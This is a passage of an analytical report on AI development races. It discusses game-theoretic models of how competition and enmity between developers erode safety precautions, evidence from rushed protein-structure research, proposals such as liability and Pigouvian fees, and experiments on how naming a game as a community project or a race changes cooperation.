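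Dubach suggests comparing how quickly capabilities spread between companies with how quickly safety practices do. He thinks capabilities have spread faster so far. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1. OpenAI produced a safety framework just as quickly, three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta took 17, prompted in part by a government deadline.

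## The view that incentives decide and words follow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their work in different terms, yet they release comparable models within months of one another. People who think that incentives decide would expect this. In their view, a company tests a model until another week of testing would cost more in lost customers than it would save in lawsuits and embarrassment, and then describes its work in whatever language suits the audience. OpenAI wrote to the Trump administration about beating China and to the public about benefiting humanity while running the same business.

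If this view is right, a new law or a smaller reward for coming first would change safety priorities even if companies kept describing their work the same way. The view can be tested only if "incentives" means revenue, market share, legal penalties and the reward for coming first. If the word also covers an engineer's pride in careful work and a founder's wish to be remembered well, no decision could count against the view.

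Most of the support for this view comes from mathematical models of how people would behave if they faced certain rewards and cared only about those. The best evidence of how people actually behave comes from biology.

### How enmity sets the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with a probability equal to the safety level it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

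Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can and still win, so it has to work out when the second-placed team would try to overtake it. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the teams' enmity *e*. The second team has two options:

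- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. It then has about that chance of a success worth 1, so this option is worth *s* − *d*.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

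With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which has an expected value of 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also has an expected value of 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

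| Leader's lead | Risk if enmity is 0.25 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The table partly supports the case for keeping a careful company ahead, since a longer lead lowers the risk in every column. But the same lead provides much less safety when the teams are hostile to each other.

In the model, race talk could raise enmity. If it persuaded teams that a rival's victory would be a disaster, the risk in the middle row could rise from 40% to 70% with no change in anyone's technology. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the second team's, because the leader cuts its precautions in response to how much its rival fears losing. On this reasoning, American talk of defeating China would do most harm by making Chinese developers more afraid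 of an American victory, which would then force the leading American developer to cut precautions.

A shared mission could instead reduce enmity between developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause amounts to a promise to treat one kind of rival without enmity.

They also found that more teams usually mean more danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Knowledge also raises the risk, from 50% to 67% when two such teams can see each other's capability, because a leader that discovers a rival close behind it cuts its precautions.

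The formula predicts less caution than AI companies currently show. The leading American companies are nearly tied, and in the model a leader with so small an advantage would take almost no precautions. Yet these companies test their AI systems, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. The model leaves out customers, courts and conscience, and at least one of these must be affecting what companies do.

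### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but firms race even when there are more.

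An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a developer who builds AGI safely gains 50, every developer loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds AGI.

| Outcome | Expected value to developer A |
|---|---|
| A builds AGI first | (60% × 50) − (40% × 100) = −10 |
| A rival builds it first | −(40% × 100) = −40 |
| Nobody builds it | 0 |

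Developer A would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, A would rather be the one. If there were fewer firms and the risk were only 20%, being first would be worth 20, and A would be racing for an ordinary profit. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that because firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

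Making the catastrophe worse does not change A's choice. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, being first would be worth −370 to A and a rival winning would be worth −400, so A would still prefer to be first by the same 30 points. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. In its "suicide region", competitors deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect whether they wait.

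These results help explain why executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic also spend billions of dollars building it. Critics of missions suspect that these executives use the warning as an excuse. Bueno de Mesquita's less cynical explanation is that firms may want industry-wide rules because common limits would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. An executive could be sincere about the danger, ask for regulation, and still hurry until the rules arrive. That fits the claim that incentives decide but weakens the claim that words merely follow, because an honest warning isn't just language chosen to suit an audience.

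### Releasing too early and too late

The same incentives do not always lead firms to rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. The product may be unsafe, and testing gives an imperfect warning. A firm that releases first wins more of the market but also shows its rival whether this kind of product is dangerous.

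The first effect tempts both firms to release too early, and the second tempts each to let the other take the risk. When the product is fairly likely to be safe, the firms can end up in a race to the bottom. When it is more dangerous, one or both may hold back even though they would earn more in total by releasing early. When it is more dangerous still, neither releases early, which is what they would also have chosen if they had cooperated. The similarity of their technology also matters, because a firm that thinks both products are probably safe expects to gain more by releasing first.

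Sometimes a race to the bottom is the only stable outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In other cases waiting would also be stable, and each firm rushes only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out" (FOMO). This is the assurance game again, so a credible promise to wait could stop the race.

Their firms can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and prevent further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that flatters its users better than an AI system nobody can control. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster is permanent and ends both firms' profits. The two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins once their technology gets ahead of that research. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if they are slightly past the safe level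 and race if they are far past it. The model assumes that danger grows more slowly as the gap between technology and safety research widens, which may explain why firms far past the safe level have little reason to stop.

Self-interest can therefore produce a pause, at least for a while. But racing remains a stable outcome in this model, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology could. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes this work as finding that secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that teams take more care when they don't know how close their rivals are. Both results can hold, because firms are less frantic in a single decision when they don't know their rivals' progress, while knowing it lets them notice when someone breaks an understanding. A government would need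 to know which situation it faced before requiring developers to disclose their progress.

### Rushing in structural biology

Economists have measured the effect of racing most carefully among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get more credit for publishing a structure first. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds almost every structure they find, along with objective measures of how well each one fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures to judge quality. They estimated the length of each project from the dates when researchers collected their data and deposited their results.

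They first predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein's structure, using what biologists knew about the protein in advance, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They treated this prediction as a measure of how much there was to win, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile with proteins at the 10th. Those at the 90th were about 60% more likely to attract two teams at once, a rise of roughly 4 percentage points from about 6%.

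Allowing for each protein's size and complexity, since important proteins might be harder to study, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein examined *structural genomics* groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to deposit a wide variety of structures for other scientists to use. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain from coming first. If difficulty explained the lower quality of important structures, the publicly funded groups should have shown the same gap in quality.

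| High-potential compared with low-potential proteins | University and industry laboratories | Effect of competition, after comparison with publicly funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete | About 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary, so a drop of 0.4 standard deviations is substantial. The estimated effect on time is larger than the raw difference because publicly funded groups spent nearly two months longer on the important proteins, while other laboratories rushed them. The two kinds of laboratory did work of about the same quality on the least important proteins.

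The quality of the publicly funded groups' work also fell as proteins became more important, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein suggest that these researchers may still have cared a little about publishing first, or that important proteins may be harder to study in ways the data don't capture. They treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate. Scientists also chose which kind of laboratory to join, so some of the difference may reflect who joined each kind.

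The publicly funded groups had a mission, but also funding that did not depend on winning. University biologists would probably also say that they work to advance knowledge or cure disease, yet they rushed the most important structures. Clancy, who writes a newsletter about research on innovation, reads the study as evidence that competition need not produce inferior work if researchers' incentives change. The data support a narrower conclusion, that groups with both a mission and different rewards did more careful work. They can't show what the rewards would have done alone, or how a mission would affect a company whose staff become rich if it wins.

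AI companies mostly resemble the university laboratories. Their staff may believe in a purpose, but being ahead brings the company investment and customers and raises the value of its shares. OpenAI came closer to the publicly funded model when it began as a non-profit without shareholders, but its founders were already writing about beating DeepMind, and there was still a race for prestige and control.

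In biology, other scientists later solved the poor structures again, usually almost from scratch, and closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A company can likewise repair many faults in an AI model by paying to redo work, but it could not repair the catastrophes that the race models describe.

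Structural biologists once had an informal rule that limited rushing. If a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, an uncertain early step, others usually left it to solve the structure. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and researchers now keep their projects secret. Someone who thinks incentives decide would predict the rule's disappearance, although it did influence how scientists competed for years.

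### Changing the rewards

If incentives decide how cautious developers are, people who want more caution should change those incentives. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, named market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons for a company to make its products safe. They argued that all three were likely to be weaker for AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and a company has little commercial reason to prevent harm to people who never bought its product.

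Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. The table matches each one to the scores in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| High trust | None of the scores, but each developer thinks the other is more likely to be careful |
| Shared upside | Raises the 3 that each gets when both are careful |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 that a lone careful developer gets |
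| Low advantage | Lowers the 5 that a lone fast developer gets |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 1 that each gets when both are fast |

Trust alone does not help in this game, but a penalty can. If a regulator fined every hasty release 3 points, a fast developer would score 2 against a careful rival and −2 against a fast one. A careful developer would still score 3 and 0, so being careful would be better in both cases.

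Liability is harder to set than a fine. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm will release a product at the socially best time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If it keeps a quarter of the value it creates and customers enjoy the rest, it should pay for a quarter of the damage. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the costs of a failure but receive only some of the gains from success. With two firms, liability also has to offset the advantage of being first, and a court cannot collect compensation after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the claimants. They therefore think that direct rules about risk, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, may be justified in a race driven by the fear of missing out.

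Shared downside is the least reliable of the five conditions. A catastrophe that hurts everyone gives developers a strong reason to seek an agreement, because it widens the gap between mutual care and mutual haste. But if it also ruins a developer that was careful alone, the payoff for being careful alone (0) falls along with the payoff for mutual haste (1), and developers are still tempted to hurry even after agreeing not to. For the same reason, making the loss larger in the earlier example did not change A's decision.

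Other proposals change who competes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer firms can reduce the risk, as can a cautious public project or one firm's credible commitment to move slowly, which in their model leads its competitors to slow down too. Taking resources away from firms doesn't always help, because extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few competitors. Mergers, however, would concentrate power in a few companies, which Altman himself has warned against.

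*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for companies to share computing power and data, and would charge a *Pigouvian* fee, one that reflects the harm an activity imposes on others. Companies that cheated would lose access to later deals. Someone would have to put a price on the added risk of catastrophe, and by the paper's own calculations the scheme would have to start before progress became too rapid. It would also depend on companies joining voluntarily, although those that already have the most computing power would gain the least.

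### Who supplies the numbers?

Defenders of the other views can reply that every model begins with assumptions about what developers want and expect, and that words may influence both. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, treat enmity between developers as a given number, but a developer's opinion of its rivals comes partly from what people say about them.

The value of coming first is another assumption, and Askell and colleagues, like Arbel and Tokson, acknowledge that it may be small. They also note that a race may have no end, in which case a small delay would hurt a company less than it would in a contest for a single prize. So a chief executive who tells his staff that the winner will take everything is giving them an estimate to use in their decisions, and he may be wrong.

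Developers also need to estimate how much their own choice affects the danger. In the example with invented numbers, suppose there are three equally capable developers and the risk is 40%. If developer A takes part, its expected value is −30, because it has a one-third chance of the −10 and a two-thirds chance of the −40. If it withdraws and the risk stays at 40%, its expected value is −40, so it should race. If its withdrawal calmed the others and the risk fell to 20%, its expected value would be −20, so it should leave. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because A can now reduce the chance that it happens. The game depends on what the players believe, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

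Someone who thinks that incentives decide can answer that competition produces these beliefs. A company that loses customers to a rival will come to dislike that rival without hearing any speeches. This explains a mature industry well, but OpenAI's founders feared a Google victory before they had any customers to lose. Words can also change incentives, as when companies lobby against safety laws.

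Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if only profit drove them. They say they don't find this plausible but assume it to study a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". An executive who hears from economists that every rival will cut corners has less reason not to do the same.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something similar, and others that probably nobody was. The first group said they would finish in 11 months on average, and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of quality control. Researchers in other fields answered the same questions, and in every field those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner.

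Only about a tenth of the biologists contacted for the survey responded, and people who say they would hurry in an imaginary project may behave differently in a real one. The result still supports both sides. Competition made the scientists plan to hurry, as someone who thinks incentives decide would expect, but the competition existed only in what they had read. A company could have the same effect on its staff by telling them that a rival is about to launch, whether or not it is true. The survey changed what researchers believed about the facts, though, whereas calling a familiar situation a race may tell nobody anything new. Laboratory studies of labels test whether a name has an effect even when it adds no information.

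## Whether a name changes choices when the rewards stay the same

Experimenters test for a label effect by having two groups play the same game for the same money, giving the game a different name in each group, and comparing how often people cooperate. If nothing else differs between the groups, the name must have caused any difference in cooperation too large to be due to chance.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

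*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, in which players faced a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The rules and payments were the same for everyone, but half the players knew it as the Wall Street Game and half as the Community Game. The players were American college students in one experiment and Israeli pilots in the other.

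A reader's summary of the article, *Paper - The name of the game* (2012), reports that in both experiments the first-round cooperation rate was roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher in the Community Game, or slightly more. Cooperation then fell in both versions because players responded to defections by defecting themselves, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

Liberman and colleagues also asked residential assistants who knew the students, and instructors who knew the pilots, to say who was likely to cooperate. The people they expected to cooperate did so no more often than the people they expected to defect. The observers also underestimated the effect of the name. Even when they considered both names, they expected a difference of only 15 to 20 points, about half the real one.

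People who judge AI companies by the character of their leaders may be making the same mistake. OpenAI's founders judged one another this way in 2017, when they argued about which of them could be trusted with AGI. But the first move in a short game is a weak test of character, and colleagues who have watched an executive make decisions for years have more evidence than a residential assistant does.

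### What a name tells people about each other

The word "community" in a game's name could change what people want, by making them feel more generous, or what they expect, by making them think the other player will cooperate. In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They called a prisoner's dilemma either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. When both players chose at the same time, the Community name again produced more cooperation.

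They then ran a version in which only one of the two players controlled her own action. If the Community name had made her more generous, she should still have cooperated more often under it, but the name made no difference. It also made no difference when the players moved one after the other. In that version, the second player can see what the first has done, and the first can invite cooperation by cooperating, so neither has much use for a hint about what the other is thinking. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names are "coordination devices", which affect people's beliefs more than their preferences.

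An experiment can also fail to detect a difference because it has too few players, so the conclusion would be shaky if it rested on one study. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020) supports it with a different change of wording, describing the same choice as either giving or taking. The wording affected both choices and beliefs in prisoner's dilemmas, but not in *dictator games*, where one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so the person dividing it has no need to guess what the other will do.

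Hsee, Imas and Li (2025), in *How Framing Influences Strategic Interactions*, changed the description of a game's outcomes rather than its name. Explanations of the prisoner's dilemma usually list what each player gets from each pair of choices. Theirs grouped the outcomes by whether the players made the same choice or different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B earlier in this report, A would read that if both choose the same, each gets 3 for care or 1 for speed, and that if they choose differently, the fast one gets 5 and the careful one 0. The information is the same, but people who read such a description thought their counterpart more likely to cooperate, and cooperated more themselves. This happened in both the prisoner's dilemma and the *stag hunt*, another name for the assurance game.

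In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott propose, as a third explanation, that a name changes how much people think their interests conflict. On this account, people see the other player as an opponent in a "stock exchange" game and as a partner in a "community" game. Seeing the other player this way is different from predicting what they will do, though one could easily lead to the other.

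### When a change of belief changes the choice

In the assurance game, race talk could make developer A hurry by lowering its confidence that B will be careful below two-thirds, as in the earlier example. A gentler name could make A careful by raising that confidence. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will be careful, and its estimate rises to 75% after governments and companies begin to describe AI development as a common project. The table gives A's average score for each choice, using the numbers from the first section.

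| Chance A gives to B being careful | Assurance game: A is careful | Assurance game: A is fast | Prisoner's dilemma: A is careful | Prisoner's dilemma: A is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The new description changes A's choice from fast to careful in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where A still does better by being fast even when it is certain that B will be careful.

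Even in the assurance game, a new name changes A's choice only if it raises A's estimate past the threshold. If it raised the estimate from 20% to 45%, A would still hurry. The threshold also varies from one game to another. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) describes a game in which two players get 9 each if both choose the first option and 7 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who took the first option gets nothing and the other gets 8. The paper suggests that people might settle on 7 each if the game were called "let's get 7" and on 9 each if it were called "let's get 9". For the second name to work, each player would have to become more than 87.5% sure that the other would choose the first option. Enmity raises the threshold too. If A came to dislike B so much that A's worst score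 fell from 0 to −2, A would need to be 80% sure, and an increase from 50% to 75% would no longer be enough.

It is harder to say how far a name can move beliefs. The 2004 experiments give a rough idea, since observers' forecasts moved by 15 to 20 points when the name changed. If a developer's estimate moved as much, a name could raise it from 50% to 65% or 70%, just below or just above the two-thirds threshold. The players' beliefs may have moved more than the observers' forecasts, as the players' behaviour did.

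### Why names matter in a prisoner's dilemma at all

The difficulty with this account is that most of the experiments used a prisoner's dilemma, where beliefs about what others will do should make no difference, and yet names changed what people did. This is probably because the players cared about more than the money. Many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and feel bad about exploiting someone who trusted them.

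Suppose A feels guilty about being fast when B has been careful, and the guilt lowers A's score for that outcome from 5 to 2. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, since that gives it 3. If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast, since 1 is better than 0. The money rewards still form a prisoner's dilemma, but A is now playing an assurance game and will be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be. A name can then change A's choice by changing that belief. If the guilt lowered A's score by only 1 point, A would be fast whatever it believed.

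So names can influence people in a prisoner's dilemma if enough of them have a conscience of this kind. A company might get one from its staff, its founders or its fear of embarrassment, but investors who want the payoff of 5 may object to giving it up. The effect of names on developers therefore depends on whether anything besides commercial reward influences them, which is the question disputed in the previous section.

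Dufwenberg and colleagues add that guilt can depend on what a person thinks others expect of her. They give the example of a dictator game, in which one person divides $1,000 and the recipient has no say. If the game were called "let's split a grand", the dictator might hand over half because she would think the recipient expected it. If it were called the "German tipping game", she might hand over a small amount without feeling guilty. Since the recipient cannot act in either case, the name would affect the choice only through what the dictator thinks the recipient expects.

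Dufwenberg and colleagues then ran an experiment in which three players each had 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player lost half a unit for each unit she put in. If she felt more than half a unit's worth of guilt for each unit she fell short of what she thought the others expected, she would do best to give the amount she thought they expected. The experimenters varied both the name, "community" or neutral, and whether players gave money to the account or took money from it. The wording affected what players expected of one another, what they thought others expected of them, and how much they contributed. The results fitted two explanations equally well: guilt, and the idea that people repay the kindness they expect from others.

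Expectations of this kind could give a mission statement some influence even when a company learns nothing about its rivals from it. When a developer publicly promises to benefit humanity, its staff and the public come to expect caution, and its executives may not want to disappoint them. But experiments with dictator games are a reason not to give this much weight. Goerg and colleagues found that wording had no effect in these games, and an earlier study found that superficial labels left dictators' choices unchanged, even though dictators in both studies could have feared disappointing the recipient.

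### Null and reversed results

Later attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed success. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, reviewed experiments that changed only the name of a game played for real money. Ellingsen and colleagues confirmed that "community" produces more cooperation than a name taken from finance, as did Columbus and colleagues. Four other studies found no significant difference. Bernold and colleagues say another three found effects in the opposite direction, but later in the article they count two of these among the studies that found no significant difference.

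They noticed two patterns in the failures. Names had weaker effects in games with several players than in two-player prisoner's dilemmas. Also, most of the studies that found no effect had compared a suggestive name with a neutral description, while most of the successful ones had compared two suggestive names. If "community" raises cooperation a little and "Wall Street" lowers it a little, comparing the two will show a larger gap than comparing either with a plain description.

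Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, concluded that people who play a neutrally described game may choose a frame of their own, and that this could affect their behaviour about as much as a name supplied by the experimenter. Similarly, a worker at an AI company who has read for years about a race with China, or who joined to cure diseases, will already have a view of what the company is doing before the chief executive gives it a name.

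The clearest reversal is in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a working paper about a repeated game in which some players moved first and others followed. Average contributions were higher when the game was called Wall Street than when it was called Community. The difference disappeared once the economists controlled for what players expected of one another and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the theory that names act through beliefs, but it also makes it hard to predict with confidence which name will help. The result is also some evidence against the finding by Ellingsen and colleagues that names stop mattering when people move in turn, though the players in Ellingsen's study did not have many rounds in which small differences could grow.

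The reversal suggests that the effect of replacing race talk with gentler words is hard to predict. "Race" might lower people's expectations of each other in one setting, while "race to the top" might raise them in another, even though both phrases describe rivalry. The effect depends on what listeners think the phrase implies about how others will act.

### An attempt to separate beliefs from preferences

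Bernold and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They called each session Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game, or simply Game. The name appeared throughout the instructions, and participants had to type it in before they began, which showed that they had noticed it.

Each participant first answered questions about dividing money with a stranger, which measured how much she cared about other people's earnings. She then joined a group of four for a *public goods game*. Every member had 20 points and could put any number of them into a group account. The experimenters multiplied the total in the account by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each member got back only 0.4 points for every point she contributed. Each member finished with 20 points if everyone kept all their points and 32 if everyone contributed them all.

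The participants said how much they would give, how much they thought the others would give, and how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The answers to the third question cannot depend on beliefs about what the others will give, because the question specifies that amount. If a name changes these answers, it must be changing preferences.

In this single game, the name did not significantly affect contributions or beliefs. Participants gave an average of 11.19 points under the Community name and 11.48 under Wall Street. Their conditional answers were slightly more generous under Wall Street, the opposite of what Bernold and colleagues expected. That was the only significant difference among six comparisons, so it could well be due to chance.

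The participants then played ten more rounds, in a new group each time, and saw the results after each round. They still gave similar amounts in the first round, but their behaviour diverged in later rounds.

| Name of the game | Average contribution in the single game (of 20 points) | Average contribution over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 11.19 | 11.19 |
| Environment | 11.88 | 9.56 |
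| Neutral ("Game") | 10.48 | 8.33 |
| Wall Street | 11.48 | 7.44 |

Contributions fell by more than half under the Wall Street name, from 10.5 points in the first round to 4.6 in the last. Most of the gap between the two names came from the Community group, which gave almost 3 points more than the neutral group, while the Wall Street group gave under 1 point less. If AI developers behaved the same way, talking about a shared mission would do more good than talking about a race would do harm.

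People who cared about others accounted for much of the difference. Under the Community name, they contributed 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last. Under Wall Street, similar people began at 49% and ended below 29%. People who mainly cared about their own earnings gave less and less under every name. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged people who were already considerate to act that way, rather than making anyone kinder. A company with many such employees might benefit more from a mission, although the recruitment experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether a mission attracts such people or makes them work harder.

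Under the Wall Street name, by contrast, knowing how much someone cared about others hardly helped predict how much they would give in the single game. This resembles the critics' fear that talk of a race leads people to set their values aside. But the Wall Street participants were no less generous on average in that game.

The experiment does not settle whether beliefs caused the later differences. Over the ten rounds, participants in the Community group expected higher contributions, but they also saw higher contributions after each round, which would raise anyone's expectations. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. There were only two sessions for each name, and the participants in a session were repeatedly regrouped with one another, so one generous session could have raised everybody's results. Bernold and colleagues say that each session counts as an independent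 observation. A standard rank test comparing two sessions with two others could not have produced a significant result, however large the gap, so the reported probability of 1 in 1,000 must have been calculated as if the participants were independent of one another.

### An AI race in an online experiment

None of these games was about AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people recruited online to play in pairs as companies competing for "technological supremacy". The analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

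Unsafe development also earned players more immediately. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But unsafe development risked a setback, which could make the winner lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

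Fernández Domingos and Han *preregistered* two main predictions, recording them in advance so as not to fit them to the results. They expected players with a 90% maximum risk to choose safe development more often than players with a 60% maximum. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by their choices among gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after players had behaved differently from what the original model predicted.

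| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The payments may explain why it mattered so little whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the rival is always safe. A player who is always safe too ties and earns 59 units. A player who is unsafe just once wins and earns an average of 103 units if the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 if it is 90%, because one unsafe round carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. The game therefore shows that people will accept some personal risk for a prize, but not how they would behave if one unsafe decision could be disastrous.

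Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if their opponent had been unsafe in the previous round than if the opponent had been safe. This resembles the loop that critics of race talk describe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect shrank by more than half and narrowly missed significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect two reckless people who happened to play each other.

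The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had themselves just been unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those in the lead were more likely to be unsafe again. Falling behind may prompt a careful player to act unsafely, but the data do not show that it drives unsafe choices in general. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these patterns are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

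Their experiment did not test whether a name alone changes behaviour, because every participant read about a technological race, a competitor and technological supremacy. A test of the race and mission frames would keep the payments the same but replace these words for half of the pairs, for example by describing two companies developing a technology to benefit the public. If the two groups' first-round choices differed, the words would have caused the difference. If those choices were the same but later ones diverged, as in Zurich, names would matter mainly by affecting how people respond to each other's choices.

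Reward structure is easier to study than the name, and economists have studied it for decades. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise earlier experiments on contests, which often found that people took greater risks when their chances of winning were low or when more of the reward went to the winner. The effects depended on factors such as gender and whether someone had won or lost before. So an executive who tells his staff that the winner takes everything is describing a contest in which people tend to take more risks.

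### From students to companies

One objection to this evidence is that students playing for a few pounds are unlike executives spending billions. The objection applies less to the Israeli pilots, who were trained professionals used to serious decisions and were affected by the name about as much as students were. But the pilots were also playing for small sums, and nobody's career depended on the result. An executive with billions at stake has more reason to work out what a rival will do, and can pay people to find out.

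A more important difference is that in the laboratory, both players learn the name from an experimenter who has no stake in who wins. Each knows that the other has heard it, so the name is a good hint about what the other will do. Rivals may suspect a trick if a chief executive describes AI as a common project, and they may never hear about an internal memo in which he promises to do whatever it takes to lead. A government, a standards body or the press could supply a more neutral name, but no one can make all the developers accept it.

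The number of developers also matters. In the assurance game with one rival, a name that raised developer A's confidence that the rival would be careful from 50% to 75% would be enough to make A careful too. Suppose instead that A has three rivals, treats their choices as independent, and will be careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all three will be. The same increase in its confidence in each rival would raise the chance that all three are careful from 12.5% to 42%, so A would still hurry. It would need to be about 87% sure of each rival. This fits the weaker effects that Bernold and colleagues noticed in larger groups, though a name that every rival hears at once might persuade them all together.

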